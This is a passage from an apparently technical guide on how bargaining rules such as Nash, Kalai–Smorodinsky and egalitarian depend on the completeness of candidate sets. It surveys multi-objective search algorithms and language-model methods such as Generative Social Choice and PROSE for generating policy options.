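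Monotonicity in its original form fails here. When c is missing, the ideal point stays at (100, 125), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves to d and the second party's utility rises from 67 to 80. A party has gained from the loss of an option, which violates the restricted axiom. Conley and Wilkie prove that the axiom holds without convexity if the parties can throw utility away. The egalitarian rule would then give (67, 67) with c and (55, 55) without it, so both parties would lose. On a real menu, the first party keeps the full 80 that b provides instead of dropping to 55.

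If the winning policy is missing from the list and another frontier policy is chosen instead, at least one party is better off, because otherwise the missing policy would dominate its replacement. At least one party will therefore usually have a reason to be content with the incomplete list, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the parties to notice gaps.

Conley and Wilkie also propose a rule of their own, the subject of their later article *An Extension of the Nash Bargaining Solution to Nonconvex Problems* (1996). It first finds the Nash choice as though lotteries were allowed, here (67.5, 67.5), and then moves from the disagreement point towards it as far as the real options permit. With all five policies, it reaches c. Without c, it stops at (55, 55), and neither party gains from the omission. But the first party has to give up 25 of the 80 that b offers, and few parties would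 accept that waste. The rule also lacks Nash's independence, so if e were missing, the second party would get about 62 instead of 67.

### Do small gaps have small effects?

A bargaining rule is *continuous* if, as a series of candidate sets approaches the full set of outcomes, the rule's choices approach its choice from the full set. A builder would want this property because it means that a nearly complete set leads to nearly the right outcome. According to Conley and Wilkie, Nash thought that any solution should at least give a single answer and be continuous.

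Without lotteries, the set of options may not be convex. Conley and Wilkie report that in that case no way of picking one winner from the options with the largest Nash product is continuous. The winner can jump when two options nearly tie. If c gave each party 66.4, its product of 4,409 would beat b's 4,400. If c gave each party 66.3, its product would be 4,396 and b would win. Lowering c by a tenth of a unit for each party would therefore cut what the second party gets from 66.4 to 55.

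Jansen and Tijs (1983), in *Continuity of bargaining solutions*, study a weaker but still useful property called *upper semicontinuity*. It applies to rules that may return several tied winners. Roughly, it means that if a series of option sets approaches a limiting set, and the rule's choices from them also approach a limit, then that limit is one of the rule's choices from the limiting set. The Nash rule has this property even without convexity. As coverage improves, its choices therefore approach the true winner if there is only one. If several options tie, its choices may approach any of them or keep switching between them. Much depends on how closeness between sets is defined, and Salonen (1996), in *Continuity Properties of Bargaining Solutions*, compares three definitions.

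Continuity, however, only describes what happens in the limit, and every search stops before reaching it. A builder therefore needs to know what a given amount of coverage guarantees.

### An error bound

Here the coverage error is more useful as a share of each party's gain than in units of utility. Suppose that for every frontier option y, the candidate set contains some x that gives every party at least (1 − ε) times its gain under y. If ε is 0.05, x gives every party at least 95 per cent of that gain.

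Let y be the Nash choice from the full frontier, with gains g₁, g₂, …, gₙ for the n parties. Its stand-in gives them at least (1 − ε)g₁, (1 − ε)g₂ and so on. Multiplying these together gives (1 − ε)ⁿ times the original product. The rule chooses the candidate with the largest product, which may be the stand-in or something better, so

*best Nash product in the set ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ × best Nash product on the frontier.*

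With ε = 0.05, the guarantee is 0.90 for two parties, 0.77 for five and 0.60 for ten. To guarantee 0.95 with ten parties, the builder would need an ε of about 0.005.

The egalitarian guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of parties grows. If the stand-in gives everyone at least (1 − ε) of their gain under y, then its smallest gain is at least (1 − ε) of the smallest gain under y, or 0.95 when ε = 0.05. The same argument works for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule if the builder knows the true ideal point. If the ideal point comes from the candidates, each party's best gain may be too low by up to a fraction ε, so the smallest share, measured against the true ideal point, is at least (1 − ε)² of what the full frontier would have allowed, or about 0.90.

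The figure of 0.60 for ten parties represents a loss of only 5 per cent for each, because the product falls to 0.60 of its former value when all ten get 95 per cent of what they could have had. The bound is also a worst case. When c is missing, its best substitute is b, which gives the second party 82 per cent of its gain under c, so ε is 0.18 and the Nash guarantee is only 0.67. The actual ratio is 0.98, because b gives the first party more, which offsets most of the second party's loss. The egalitarian rule doesn't allow such compensation, and its actual ratio is 0.82, the same as its guarantee.

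### What the score hides

The main reason to distrust a good score is that one party's gain can offset the other's loss in the Nash product. Moving from c to b lowers the product by only 2 per cent, even though the second party loses 18 per cent of its gain and the first party's gain rises by 19 per cent. When one party's gain rises by a fraction t and the other's falls by the same fraction, the product changes by a factor of (1 + t)(1 − t), or 1 − t², so a shift of 10 per cent lowers it by only 1 per cent.

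A missing option sometimes leaves the score under the Nash rule unchanged. Xu and Yoshihara discuss a problem with the outcomes (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), which all have a product of 36. A search that misses the first outcome still scores perfectly, but the most the second party can get falls from 12 to 6. With more parties, one can lose a lot while the others each gain a little. If nine parties each gain 8 per cent and the tenth loses half of what it had, the product is almost unchanged.

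The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules guarantee every party a minimum, but a party well above that minimum can still fall to it. Suppose the egalitarian rule would choose (60, 100) from the full frontier, but the search misses that option and the rule picks (100, 59) instead. The egalitarian score, which is the lower of the two payoffs, drops only from 60 to 59, while the second party loses 41 per cent of its payoff.

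For this reason, a builder who claims some ε should show the parties the near-winners as well as the winner. The stand-in for the true Nash choice must score at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of the best product in the set. A list of every candidate at or above that threshold therefore includes at least one that gives each party (1 − ε) or more of what it would have received from the Nash choice on the full frontier. With two parties and ε = 0.05, the list covers every candidate within about 10 per cent of the top. When c is missing and ε is 0.18, the list consists of b and d, and the second party can see that the choice between them is open to argument. With ten parties and ε = 0.05, the threshold is about 40 per cent below the top, and the list could be too long to help much.

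### Where each rule needs coverage

A builder with limited time can use the rule to decide where to search. Suppose the set contains a, b, d and e, and a and e really are the best options each party could get. The best score so far then limits where a missing winner could lie.

| Rule | Best score so far | First party must get more than | Second party must get more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 4,400 (b) | 35.2 | 44 |
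| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.50 (d) | 50 | 62.5 |
| Egalitarian | 55 (b) | 55 | 55 |

To beat a product of 4,400 when the second party can't get more than 125, an option must give the first party more than 4,400/125, or 35.2. The same calculation gives the second party's threshold. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, an option must give each party more than half of its best gain. The missing policy c clears all these thresholds.

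The egalitarian rule needs the least coverage, only the small region of the frontier where the parties gain about equally. The location of that region depends on the units used to measure gains, so if the parties still dispute the units, the builder has to cover a wider stretch. The Nash rule needs a broad middle region but not the exact ends, provided someone can put an upper limit on what each party could get.

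The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires options in a fairly small central region of the frontier, and the option at each party's end must be found accurately. With ten parties, this means ten extra searches, each for the policy that does the most for one party while leaving none below its disagreement utility. That is still far less work than covering the whole frontier. Binois and colleagues note that the number of points needed to approximate a whole frontier grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and they designed a method that searches directly for the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice. A general measure of coverage, such as the hypervolume (the size of the region that the set dominates), can be high even when one of the ends is missing. A missing end hurts the party it belongs to, so each party has good reason to check its own.

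If the parties haven't yet agreed on a rule, the builder can start with the Nash rule's region, which is the widest of the three, and add both ends. In the example, that covers every place where a missing policy could change the choice under any of the three rules.

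## Generating options with search algorithms

A search algorithm can generate the candidate set when a computer can calculate each party's utility from each policy, for instance by running a simulator. Most such algorithms use a formula to combine the parties' utilities into one score, search for the policy with the highest score, and then repeat the search with a different formula. The choice of formulas largely determines which policies the search can never find.

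### Weighted sums

The simplest score is a weighted sum. The builder gives the first party's utility a weight w between 0 and 1, and the second party's utility a weight of 1 − w. The five policies from the running example score as follows, with the winner at each weight in bold.

| Policy | Score | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (100, 10) | 10 + 90w | 46 | 55 | 64 | **82** |
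| b (80, 55) | 55 + 25w | 65 | **67.5** | **70** | 75 |
| c (67, 67) | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| d (50, 80) | 80 − 30w | 68 | 65 | 62 | 56 |
| e (10, 125) | 125 − 115w | **79** | **67.5** | 56 | 33 |

Policy e wins when w is below 0.5, b wins between 0.5 and about 0.69, and a wins above that. Policy c comes closest to winning at w = 0.5, where it trails by half a point, and d always trails by at least 2.5 points. A builder who tried a thousand weights would still find only a, b and e. All three bargaining rules select b from that set.

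A frontier option is *supported* if it has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. Policies c and d are unsupported because, on a graph of the two parties' utilities, the straight line from b to e passes just above them.

Lotteries make the points on that line available as options. As noted earlier, one mixture of b and e is slightly better than c for both parties. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves the general result for two parties who build a machine together. The proof assumes that the machine can draw a random number before it acts and let the draw decide which policy it follows from then on. Under that assumption, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities.

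The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but a search with those weights may return a different policy. Policies b and e, and every lottery between them, score 67.5 at w = 0.5, so a solver can return any of them. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, note that weighted-sum methods tend in practice to return the corners, here b and e. If the parties accept lotteries, the builder should therefore calculate the mixtures separately, which takes almost no computation once the search has found the corners.

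Critch's main result is that when parties disagree about the facts, adding up their utilities under a single shared model of the world is generally not Pareto optimal. To be Pareto optimal, the machine has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs and, over time, give more priority to the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed. A search that trains every policy in one agreed model therefore misses policies under which both parties would expect to do better.

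Lotteries can't be used in many settings. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2024) note that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability, and give medical treatment protocols as an example. They also describe a partial substitute for decisions that repeat. Suppose a robot can either collect a package, worth 3 on one objective, or deliver one, worth 3 on the other. If later rewards count for 10 per cent less at each step, always collecting yields (30, 0) and always delivering yields (0, 30). If the robot remembers its last action, it can alternate between the two, which yields about (15.8, 14.2) without any randomness. This doesn't work for a one-off decision, such as where to build a reservoir.

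### Floors instead of weights

The *ε-constraint method* maximises one party's utility while requiring that every other party get at least a stated amount, called a floor. (ε is the traditional symbol for the floor and is unrelated to the coverage error.) Suppose the builder maximises the first party's utility and raises the second party's floor in steps. With no floor, the search returns a, which gives the second party 10. It returns b when the floor is just above 10 and c when the floor is just above 55, and the next two searches return d and e. A sixth search, with the floor just above 125, finds nothing. The six searches have found all five policies, including the two that no weights could reach.

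A builder who fixes the floors in advance can still miss policies. Searches with floors of 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 return a, b, b, d, e and e. They miss policy c, which a search returns only when the floor is above 55 and no higher than 67. Adding parties greatly increases the number of searches needed. Ten parties need nine floors, and trying every combination of ten levels for each floor would take a billion searches.

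Each search can also be hard. Röpke and colleagues prove that a close relative of the method works for any class of policies. In this variant, the builder sets a floor for every party and maximises the sum of their utilities, which yields a frontier policy above the floors if a suitable one exists. When the model is known and finite, a computer can find the best randomised policy of this kind in polynomial time. The same problem is NP-complete for deterministic policies without memory, so refusing lotteries makes the search harder and also changes the frontier.

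If the whole problem can be written as logical formulas, a builder can set the floors systematically. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (Li, Jiang and Xue, 2026) builds on an older method that lays a grid over the possible outcomes, with each level a fixed factor above the last. At each grid point, a satisfiability solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) checks whether any option meets all the floors. With a factor of 1.05, the result includes, for every option on the frontier, one that gives each party at least 95 per cent as much utility. If utilities run from 1 to 100, the grid has about 95 levels per party, which makes roughly 9,000 points for two parties and nearly 8 billion for five.

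Li and colleagues extend the method to utilities that are averages over random events. The guarantee then holds with a probability the builder chooses. They tested the method on strengthening road networks and designing supply chains, where it covered the frontier better than several competing solvers. Problems like these translate into logic fairly easily, unlike most policies encoded in large neural networks.

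### Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning

An *evolutionary algorithm* keeps a population of candidates, creates new ones by altering and combining old ones, and discards those that others dominate. It usually also favours candidates in parts of the frontier where there are few others. It needs no weights, so it can find c and d, and it works with almost any simulator. However, it gives no guarantee and works poorly with many parties. Binois and colleagues write that such algorithms perform well with two or three objectives but poorly with four or more, because almost every candidate becomes non-dominated.

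When there are many parties, an algorithm that selects by dominance has very little basis for choosing between candidates. If two random candidates have unrelated utilities, the chance that one dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two parties, 1 in 8 with four and about 1 in 500 with ten. In one test with nine objectives, Binois and colleagues found that only 55 of 400 candidates were dominated.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* trains policies that act over many steps. Methods that reward a weighted sum of the objectives can't find unsupported policies and may cover the supported ones unevenly. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) starts from policies that are each best for one objective and follows the frontier from there. On a robot control task with three objectives, this produced many policies along the edges of the frontier and too few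 in its interior. This is bad for bargaining because compromises among all three parties lie in the interior. The method therefore adds a stage that shifts the weights towards sparse regions. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) instead identifies the larger gaps in the frontier found so far and fine-tunes policies near them.

When the decision process and its rewards are fully known, a search can move along the frontier from one policy to the next. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) describes a method that starts from a deterministic frontier policy, changes its action in one state, and checks that the new policy is on the frontier. This works because neighbouring outcomes on the frontier always have policies that differ in at most one state. But the check also requires every mixture of the old and new policies to be on the frontier, so the method suits parties who accept lotteries. In the example,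 it would skip c and d.

The *Tchebycheff* score can find policies that weighted sums can't. It is calculated by multiplying each party's shortfall from its best utility by a weight and taking the largest result. The policy with the lowest score is chosen. With equal weights, that is d, whose shortfalls are 50 and 45, rather than c, whose shortfalls are 33 and 58. If the builder instead divides each shortfall by that party's best gain, c wins, with a largest shortfall of 0.464 against 0.50 for d.

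Kubo and colleagues train a single neural network with a smoothed version of this score, so the user can get different policies by entering different weights. For small, fully specified problems with randomised policies, they prove that every set of positive weights leads to exactly one frontier outcome, that every frontier outcome has weights leading to it, and that outcomes change gradually as the weights change. These proofs don't cover the neural network. On eight standard test tasks, the network had the best average rank on hypervolume among recent methods.

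### Keeping track of unexplored regions

Röpke and colleagues designed *iterated Pareto referent optimisation* (IPRO) to track where frontier policies could still lie. IPRO first finds each party's best policy, here a and e. Any other frontier policy must give the first party between 10 and 100 and the second between 10 and 125. IPRO takes the lower corner of an unexplored region and searches for a policy that gives every party more than that corner. If it finds one, it rules out all outcomes that are worse for everyone or better for everyone than the new policy. If it finds none, it stops searching that region.

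The table below shows the algorithm's steps on the example when it searches the largest region first. The last column shows how far any undiscovered frontier policy could be from the nearest one found, measured for the party with the larger difference.

| Search | Parties must get more than | Found | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | a and e | 90 |
| 1 | (10, 10) | c | 57 |
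| 2 | (10, 67) | d | 40 |
| 3 | (67, 10) | b | 40 |
| 4 | (10, 80) | nothing | 20 |
| 5 | (80, 10) | nothing | 13 |
| 6 | (50, 67) | nothing | 12 |
| 7 | (67, 55) | nothing | 0 |

More than half of the searches find nothing, but the reduction in error after the third search comes from those searches. A builder who can tolerate an error of 12 can skip the last search.

Röpke and colleagues compared three versions of IPRO, each using a different learning algorithm, with two weighted-sum methods. They ran each method with five random seeds and reported the average error of the final set.

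| Task | Objectives | IPRO, three versions | Weighted sums, two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine seeking treasure | 2 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.2 | 5.2, 28.6 |
| Mining cart | 3 | 0.54, 0.66, 1.11 | 0.42, 0.42 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 2.84, 5.75, 15.02 | 8.5, 11.41 |

The weighted-sum methods did much worse on the submarine task, which has unsupported options. They did slightly better on the mining task, which was designed with the intention that it have only supported ones. IPRO's performance on the robot task depended heavily on the learning algorithm inside it, since its three versions include both the best and the worst result in that row. The true frontiers were estimates too, pooled from everything any method found, so a policy that all of them missed didn't count as an error.

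If a neural network fails to find a policy that exists, IPRO wrongly closes a region, though it can backtrack when a later result reveals the mistake. The worst-case number of searches also grows quickly with the number of parties. If each party's utility spans 100 units and the builder wants an error of at most 5, IPRO may need up to 39 searches for two parties, 1,141 for three and 723,901 for five, and each search may be a full training run.

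*Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (Speziali, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that avoids most of that work by letting a person decide where to search. It was developed for people with limited mobility in Amsterdam. In each round, the user looks at a route and says what to improve, such as the number of crossings. The algorithm then searches an unexplored region that offers this, and the user keeps whichever route they prefer. In interviews, the intended users said they wouldn't go through more than a couple of rounds. One test used 300 simulated users and, instead of real routes, two artificial frontiers of 30 outcome vectors each. In the first few rounds, the best option the algorithm had found was worth more to the average user than the best one found by a method that needs the whole frontier beforehand.

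The method suits a single traveller. With several parties, whoever steers the search also decides which regions it skips, and so gains the kind of agenda control described earlier. The parties could take turns steering, but Speziali and colleagues didn't test that.

### Searching for the bargaining point itself

IPRO's first search in the example found c because the version that Röpke and colleagues tested maximizes the smallest gain above the corner, with each party's gain scaled to that party's range. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with (10, 10) as the disagreement point, so a builder who needs only that rule's choice could stop after the first search.

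The Nash choice is also practical to search for if the parties accept lotteries. The builder maximises the sum of the logarithms of the parties' expected gains, which is largest when the product of those gains is largest. This score is concave, meaning roughly that any local maximum is also the overall maximum, and Röpke and colleagues note that efficient methods with guaranteed convergence exist for concave scores. The guarantee does not apply without lotteries.

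Binois and colleagues designed their search for the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice to handle problems where each candidate is slow to evaluate. One of their test cases, a simulation of how people use a building, took about half an hour per run. They use *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the candidates evaluated so far and uses it to choose the next one. Policies are also slow to evaluate when the only way to learn their value to a party is to ask that party.

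The search starts with a small set of candidates spread over the whole range of possible designs. The statistical model then generates many possible versions of the objectives, all consistent with the results so far. For each version, the algorithm calculates the ideal point, the disagreement point and the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice. If these choices are widely scattered, the true one is still uncertain, so the algorithm evaluates the candidate whose result should reduce the scatter most.

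To keep the calculation manageable, the algorithm considers only a few hundred candidates at each step, most of them likely to lie near the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice. To help locate the ideal point, it adds the candidate with the highest *expected improvement* on each objective, which is the average amount by which the model predicts the candidate will beat the best value so far. The disagreement point is the nadir by default, so the algorithm also adds candidates that may have the worst value of some objective on the frontier. It can leave these out if the parties supply a disagreement point. Each simulated version has its own ideal point, so uncertainty about the extremes adds to the scatter, and the algorithm uses evaluations to reduce that uncertainty when this helps to locate the compromise.

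Binois and colleagues tested their search on two artificial problems with known solutions, one with four objectives and one with six. They measured how far the smallest share in the solution they found fell short of the smallest share in the true solution. With 70 evaluations on the first problem and 90 on the second, out of as many as 10 million possible designs, the search clearly beat a simpler strategy that took turns looking for the ideal point, the nadir and the compromise. A few runs found the exact solution. Another search, which aimed for a large hypervolume, did worse than random sampling on the four-objective problem because it never looked for central compromises.

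The realistic tests are harder to interpret because nobody knows the right answers. When the method tuned a neural network for eight objectives, the smallest share rose by only about 1 per cent during the search, which Binois and colleagues attribute to a very distant nadir. They also tried simplifying the six-objective problem by searching for two objectives at a time. Results improved for those two, but on average the other four lost more than the two gained. When six parties must choose, searching on behalf of only two is therefore unlikely to be a good way to save effort.

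Targeted search is better when there are many parties or each evaluation is slow, provided the parties have already fixed the rule and the disagreement point. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, argue that a few hundred evaluations can't accurately represent a complicated ten-dimensional frontier. Even if they could, the person choosing would have a very large number of options and no obvious way to compare them.

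A targeted search gives the parties no menu to compare. In the example, it returns only c, so the second party can't see that d would give it 13 more and the first party 17 less. If the parties later change the rule, someone has to search again. A builder can reduce this problem by running a targeted search for each of the three rules and another for each party's best option. For ten parties that takes thirteen searches, and the parties at least see the extremes and whether the rules lead to different options.

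### A procedure for the builder

The choice of method depends mainly on the number of parties, whether they accept lotteries, and how long it takes to evaluate a candidate.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Two or three parties, and an exact solver for the problem | ε-constraint, or a grid of floors |
| Two or three parties who accept lotteries | Weighted sums, then mixtures of the policies found |
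| Two or three parties who refuse lotteries, and policies that need training | IPRO |
| Two or three parties, and a fast simulator but no solver | Evolutionary algorithm |
| Four or more parties | Direct search for the bargaining point |
| Any number of parties, and slow evaluations | Bayesian optimisation aimed at the bargaining point |

Whichever method the builder chooses, the first step is to search separately for each party's best acceptable option, which the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule needs. If several options tie for a party, the builder should keep one that no other option dominates. These searches also show each party the most it could hope for, but they are a poor source for a disagreement point because, with three or more parties, a party's worst value among these options can be well above or below its worst value on the frontier.

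The builder should then run the main search with several seeds, the numbers that set an algorithm's random choices, and pool the results. One weighted-sum method that Röpke and colleagues tested on the submarine task had an average error of 28.6 with a spread of 46.8 over five seeds, so a single run could have made the method look far better or worse than it is. The builder should keep dominated candidates in the pool until after verification, in case the candidate that dominates them fails.

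Running more seeds doesn't fill a gap caused by the method itself. In the example, every run of a weighted-sum search returns some or all of a, b and e. The builder should therefore finish with a few searches that use a different method and target the gaps between neighbouring options. Between b and e, the builder would search for a policy that gives the first party more than 10 and the second more than 55, and would find c or d. The builder can repeat this in each remaining gap until the searches find nothing or the gaps are smaller than the error they are willing to report.

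## Generating options with language models

The search methods described so far need a program that can calculate what each policy is worth to each party. Often there isn't one, because the options are written plans, such as the terms of a treaty or a strategy for a town centre. Nobody can list every possible text, and a text has no numerical settings for an algorithm to adjust. But a language model can write such plans and estimate how much a particular person would like each one.

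In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) turned these two abilities into a procedure whose output comes with a proof. They point to the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union. An intermediate arrangement that wasn't on the ballot might have had much more support.

### Two queries and a loop

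Participants first describe their views in their own words. The procedure then asks a language model two kinds of question. In a *discriminative query*, the model predicts one participant's utility for one statement. In a *generative query*, the model receives a group and a number r, and writes the statement that gives the group's r-th most satisfied member as much utility as possible. If r is the size of the group, the statement maximizes the utility of the least satisfied member, as the egalitarian rule does when every disagreement utility is zero. If r is 1, the statement only has to suit one member.

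Suppose 100 people want a slate of five statements, each representing 20 people. In the first round, the model writes the statement that gets the strongest support from its 20th-strongest supporter. The procedure assigns the 20 strongest supporters to that statement and sets them aside. It then repeats this with the remaining 80 people, and after five rounds everyone has a statement. The statements may contradict one another because the slate is meant to show the range of opinion rather than settle the matter.

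Fish and colleagues prove that the slate has a property they call *balanced justified representation*. This means that if a group is large enough to deserve its own statement, and its members would all like the same statement to a certain degree, then at least one of them likes their assigned statement at least that much.

Formally, let there be n people and k statements, and let uᵢ(α) be person i's utility for statement α. A slate has the property if it is possible to assign each person i to a statement ω(i) on it, with numbers per statement as equal as possible, so that no group S, possible statement α and threshold θ meet all three of these conditions:

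- S contains at least n/k people.
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S.
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S.

To prove this, suppose a group of at least 20 people would each get at least θ from some statement α, and consider the first round in which the procedure sets one of them aside. The whole group was still present when that round began, so α would have given at least 20 of the remaining people θ or more. The generative query returns the statement with the highest level that at least 20 of the remaining people would all reach, so everyone set aside in that round, including the group member, gets at least θ.

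Here α can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has written. Certificates for individual policies could not support such a claim. But one satisfied member is enough to defeat a group's complaint, even if the other 19 are badly served. And because θ is the same for everyone, the property requires the parties' utilities to be comparable, as the egalitarian rule does.

The proof also assumes that the model answers every query perfectly, and the generative query must include the views of every participant not yet assigned a statement. Fish and colleagues show that, in general, any procedure using shorter queries needs exponentially many of them. If people's preferences have enough structure, though, querying the model about a random sample of participants gives the guarantee with high probability.

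In a trial on abortion policy, researchers collected the views of 100 US residents and used a language model to write five statements. They then asked a fresh sample of 100 residents how well their assigned statement captured their view. Eighty-four answered "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". The statements suited most people, but the trial couldn't show whether a statement the model never wrote would have suited them better.

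### When the queries make mistakes

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, drop the assumption of perfect answers. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a word budget, of which each person controls an equal share. If 100 people share 100 words, a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters. Four numbers describe the errors:

- β is the largest error in a predicted utility.
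- γ is the fraction of the achievable support that the generative query finds. If the best statement would have 30 supporters and γ is 0.8, the query returns one with at least 24.
- δ is how far those supporters' utility may fall below the level requested.
- μ describes wasted length. The query only has to compete with statements up to μ times the permitted length. Boehmer and colleagues added this number because GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they used, often stopped well short of its word limit.

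Perfect queries have β = δ = 0 and γ = μ = 1.

The new algorithm starts at the highest level of utility. For each permitted length, it requests the statement that would give the most people at least that level of utility. If the statement has enough supporters for its length, the algorithm adds it to the slate and sets those supporters aside. When no more statements qualify, it lowers the level and repeats the process.

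The resulting guarantee is (2β + δ, 1/(γμ)). The first number is a tolerance in utility, and the second is how many times larger than its fair share a group must be before it can complain. The error β counts twice because the algorithm can misjudge utility twice. It may underestimate how much people like a good statement, and so overlook it until the level has dropped by β. It may then overestimate how much they like the statement it assigns them, so they may lose up to another β in utility.

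With γ = μ = 0.8, the second number is 1/0.64, or about 1.56. A group that wants a 20-word statement therefore needs 32 members before the statement's absence counts as a violation, compared with 20 if the queries were perfect. If people rate statements from 1 to 6 and β and δ are both 1, the tolerance is 3 points. Even if every member of a group would give a missing statement a 6, its absence is then not a violation if at least one member gives their assigned statement a 3.

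A better algorithm could not improve these figures much. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm using such queries can guarantee a tolerance below 2β + δ, so the tolerance is already optimal. For group size, they rule out any guarantee with a factor of (1/μ) × |W|/(γ|W| + 1) or less, where |W| is the number of statements on the slate. With γ = μ = 0.8, this bound is 1.25 for five statements and 1.47 for twenty, and it approaches 1.56 as the slate grows. This leaves a gap between the bound and the current guarantee on short slates. A modified algorithm closes that gap when all statements cost the same and the builder knows γ and μ.

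These are worst cases, and in simulations with 60 artificial participants, every version of the algorithm did much better than the guarantee. But with moderate errors (β = δ = 1, γ = μ = 0.85), the most thorough version still violated the exact property in 45 of 100 runs, compared with none when queries were perfect.

The algorithm can run without the size of the errors being known, but stating its guarantee requires knowing it. A builder can estimate β by asking participants to rate some statements and comparing their ratings with the predictions. The builder can't check γ this way because it compares the statement the model wrote with the best one anybody could have written. If the model consistently misses some kinds of good statements, γ is low and the builder has no direct way to notice.

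### The PROSE experiments

Boehmer and colleagues tested a practical version called PROSE, the Proportional Slate Engine, in which GPT-4o answers both kinds of query. They found that GPT-4o struggled to identify groups of people who agree, so PROSE first groups participants by comparing numerical summaries of their texts, and then asks GPT-4o to write one statement for each group.

Three of the four datasets each consist of 80 patients' reviews of a drug. The fourth contains comments by 41 people on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. The slates could be up to about 160 words long. For each dataset, the researchers checked how many of 100 other statements a large enough group would have had a right to under the exact property. The table gives that share, and lower is better.

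| Dataset | PROSE | PROSE with no word limits | One prompt per cluster | One prompt with everyone's texts | One prompt without texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings | **0.19** | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | **0.14** | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Obesity | **0.10** | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Bowling Green | **0.05** | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

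PROSE had the lowest violation rate on every dataset, even compared with a version whose slates were two to three times as long. The average participant also scored higher under PROSE than under any alternative, although two of those differences, both on the obesity reviews, were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

GPT-4o judged all these slates by scoring how well each statement matched each participant's text, using a different and more elaborate prompt from the one inside PROSE. As a check, the researchers compared its scores with real votes by 51 Bowling Green participants. For 84 per cent of them, the comments they had voted for scored higher on average than the ones they had voted against. This suggests that the scores capture broad likes and dislikes, but it is weaker evidence that they capture fine differences between two statements a person would support.

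The 100 test statements are a bigger problem for assessing completeness, because PROSE generated them during its run. The test can reveal a good statement that GPT-4o wrote and PROSE then rejected, but not one that GPT-4o never wrote. It probably also favours PROSE, which had already considered those statements for its own slate. But the two single-prompt methods had an advantage too, because the researchers used the judge's own scores to assign people to the statements those methods produced.

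Generating policies is harder still than generating opinions. Boehmer and colleagues discuss using their method for participatory budgeting, where residents decide how to spend part of a city's money. The model would have to invent projects that people want and can afford, and someone would have to work out what each one costs. In 2025 they judged that GPT-4o could not do this, but expected that later models might.

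### How much language models repeat themselves

If γ depends on what the model generates, it matters whether models keep generating the same things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. A score of 1 means two lists point in the same direction. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models from the same company sometimes wrote identical mottos.

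These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same kind of prose. This doesn't explain all of it, because the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. There is also no human comparison, so nobody knows whether people would have repeated themselves less.

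Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly, by asking 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and using a model to label the 750 answers. The river metaphor appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. The answers also included dozens of other images, but many of these came from a few models that tended to answer with a list. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85 per cent used the river.

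Whether people would also say "river" matters if the worry is that AI will narrow human culture, but it matters less to someone building a candidate set who has drawn 750 samples and received mostly one idea. *PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for making samples more varied, describes how collapse leaves "rare but stronger outputs harder to discover". Drawing more samples can help find a compromise that a model rarely proposes, but not one that it never proposes. If the model proposes a compromise 1 per cent of the time, 50 independent samples will miss it about 60 per cent of the time, and 300 will miss it about 5 per cent of the time.

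Smaller models showed a similar tendency on a word test. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models from three families a standard creativity task, which asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up a quarter of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three families. None of these experiments involved policies, so they don't show how large the tendency is in policy design, and a builder should test for it.

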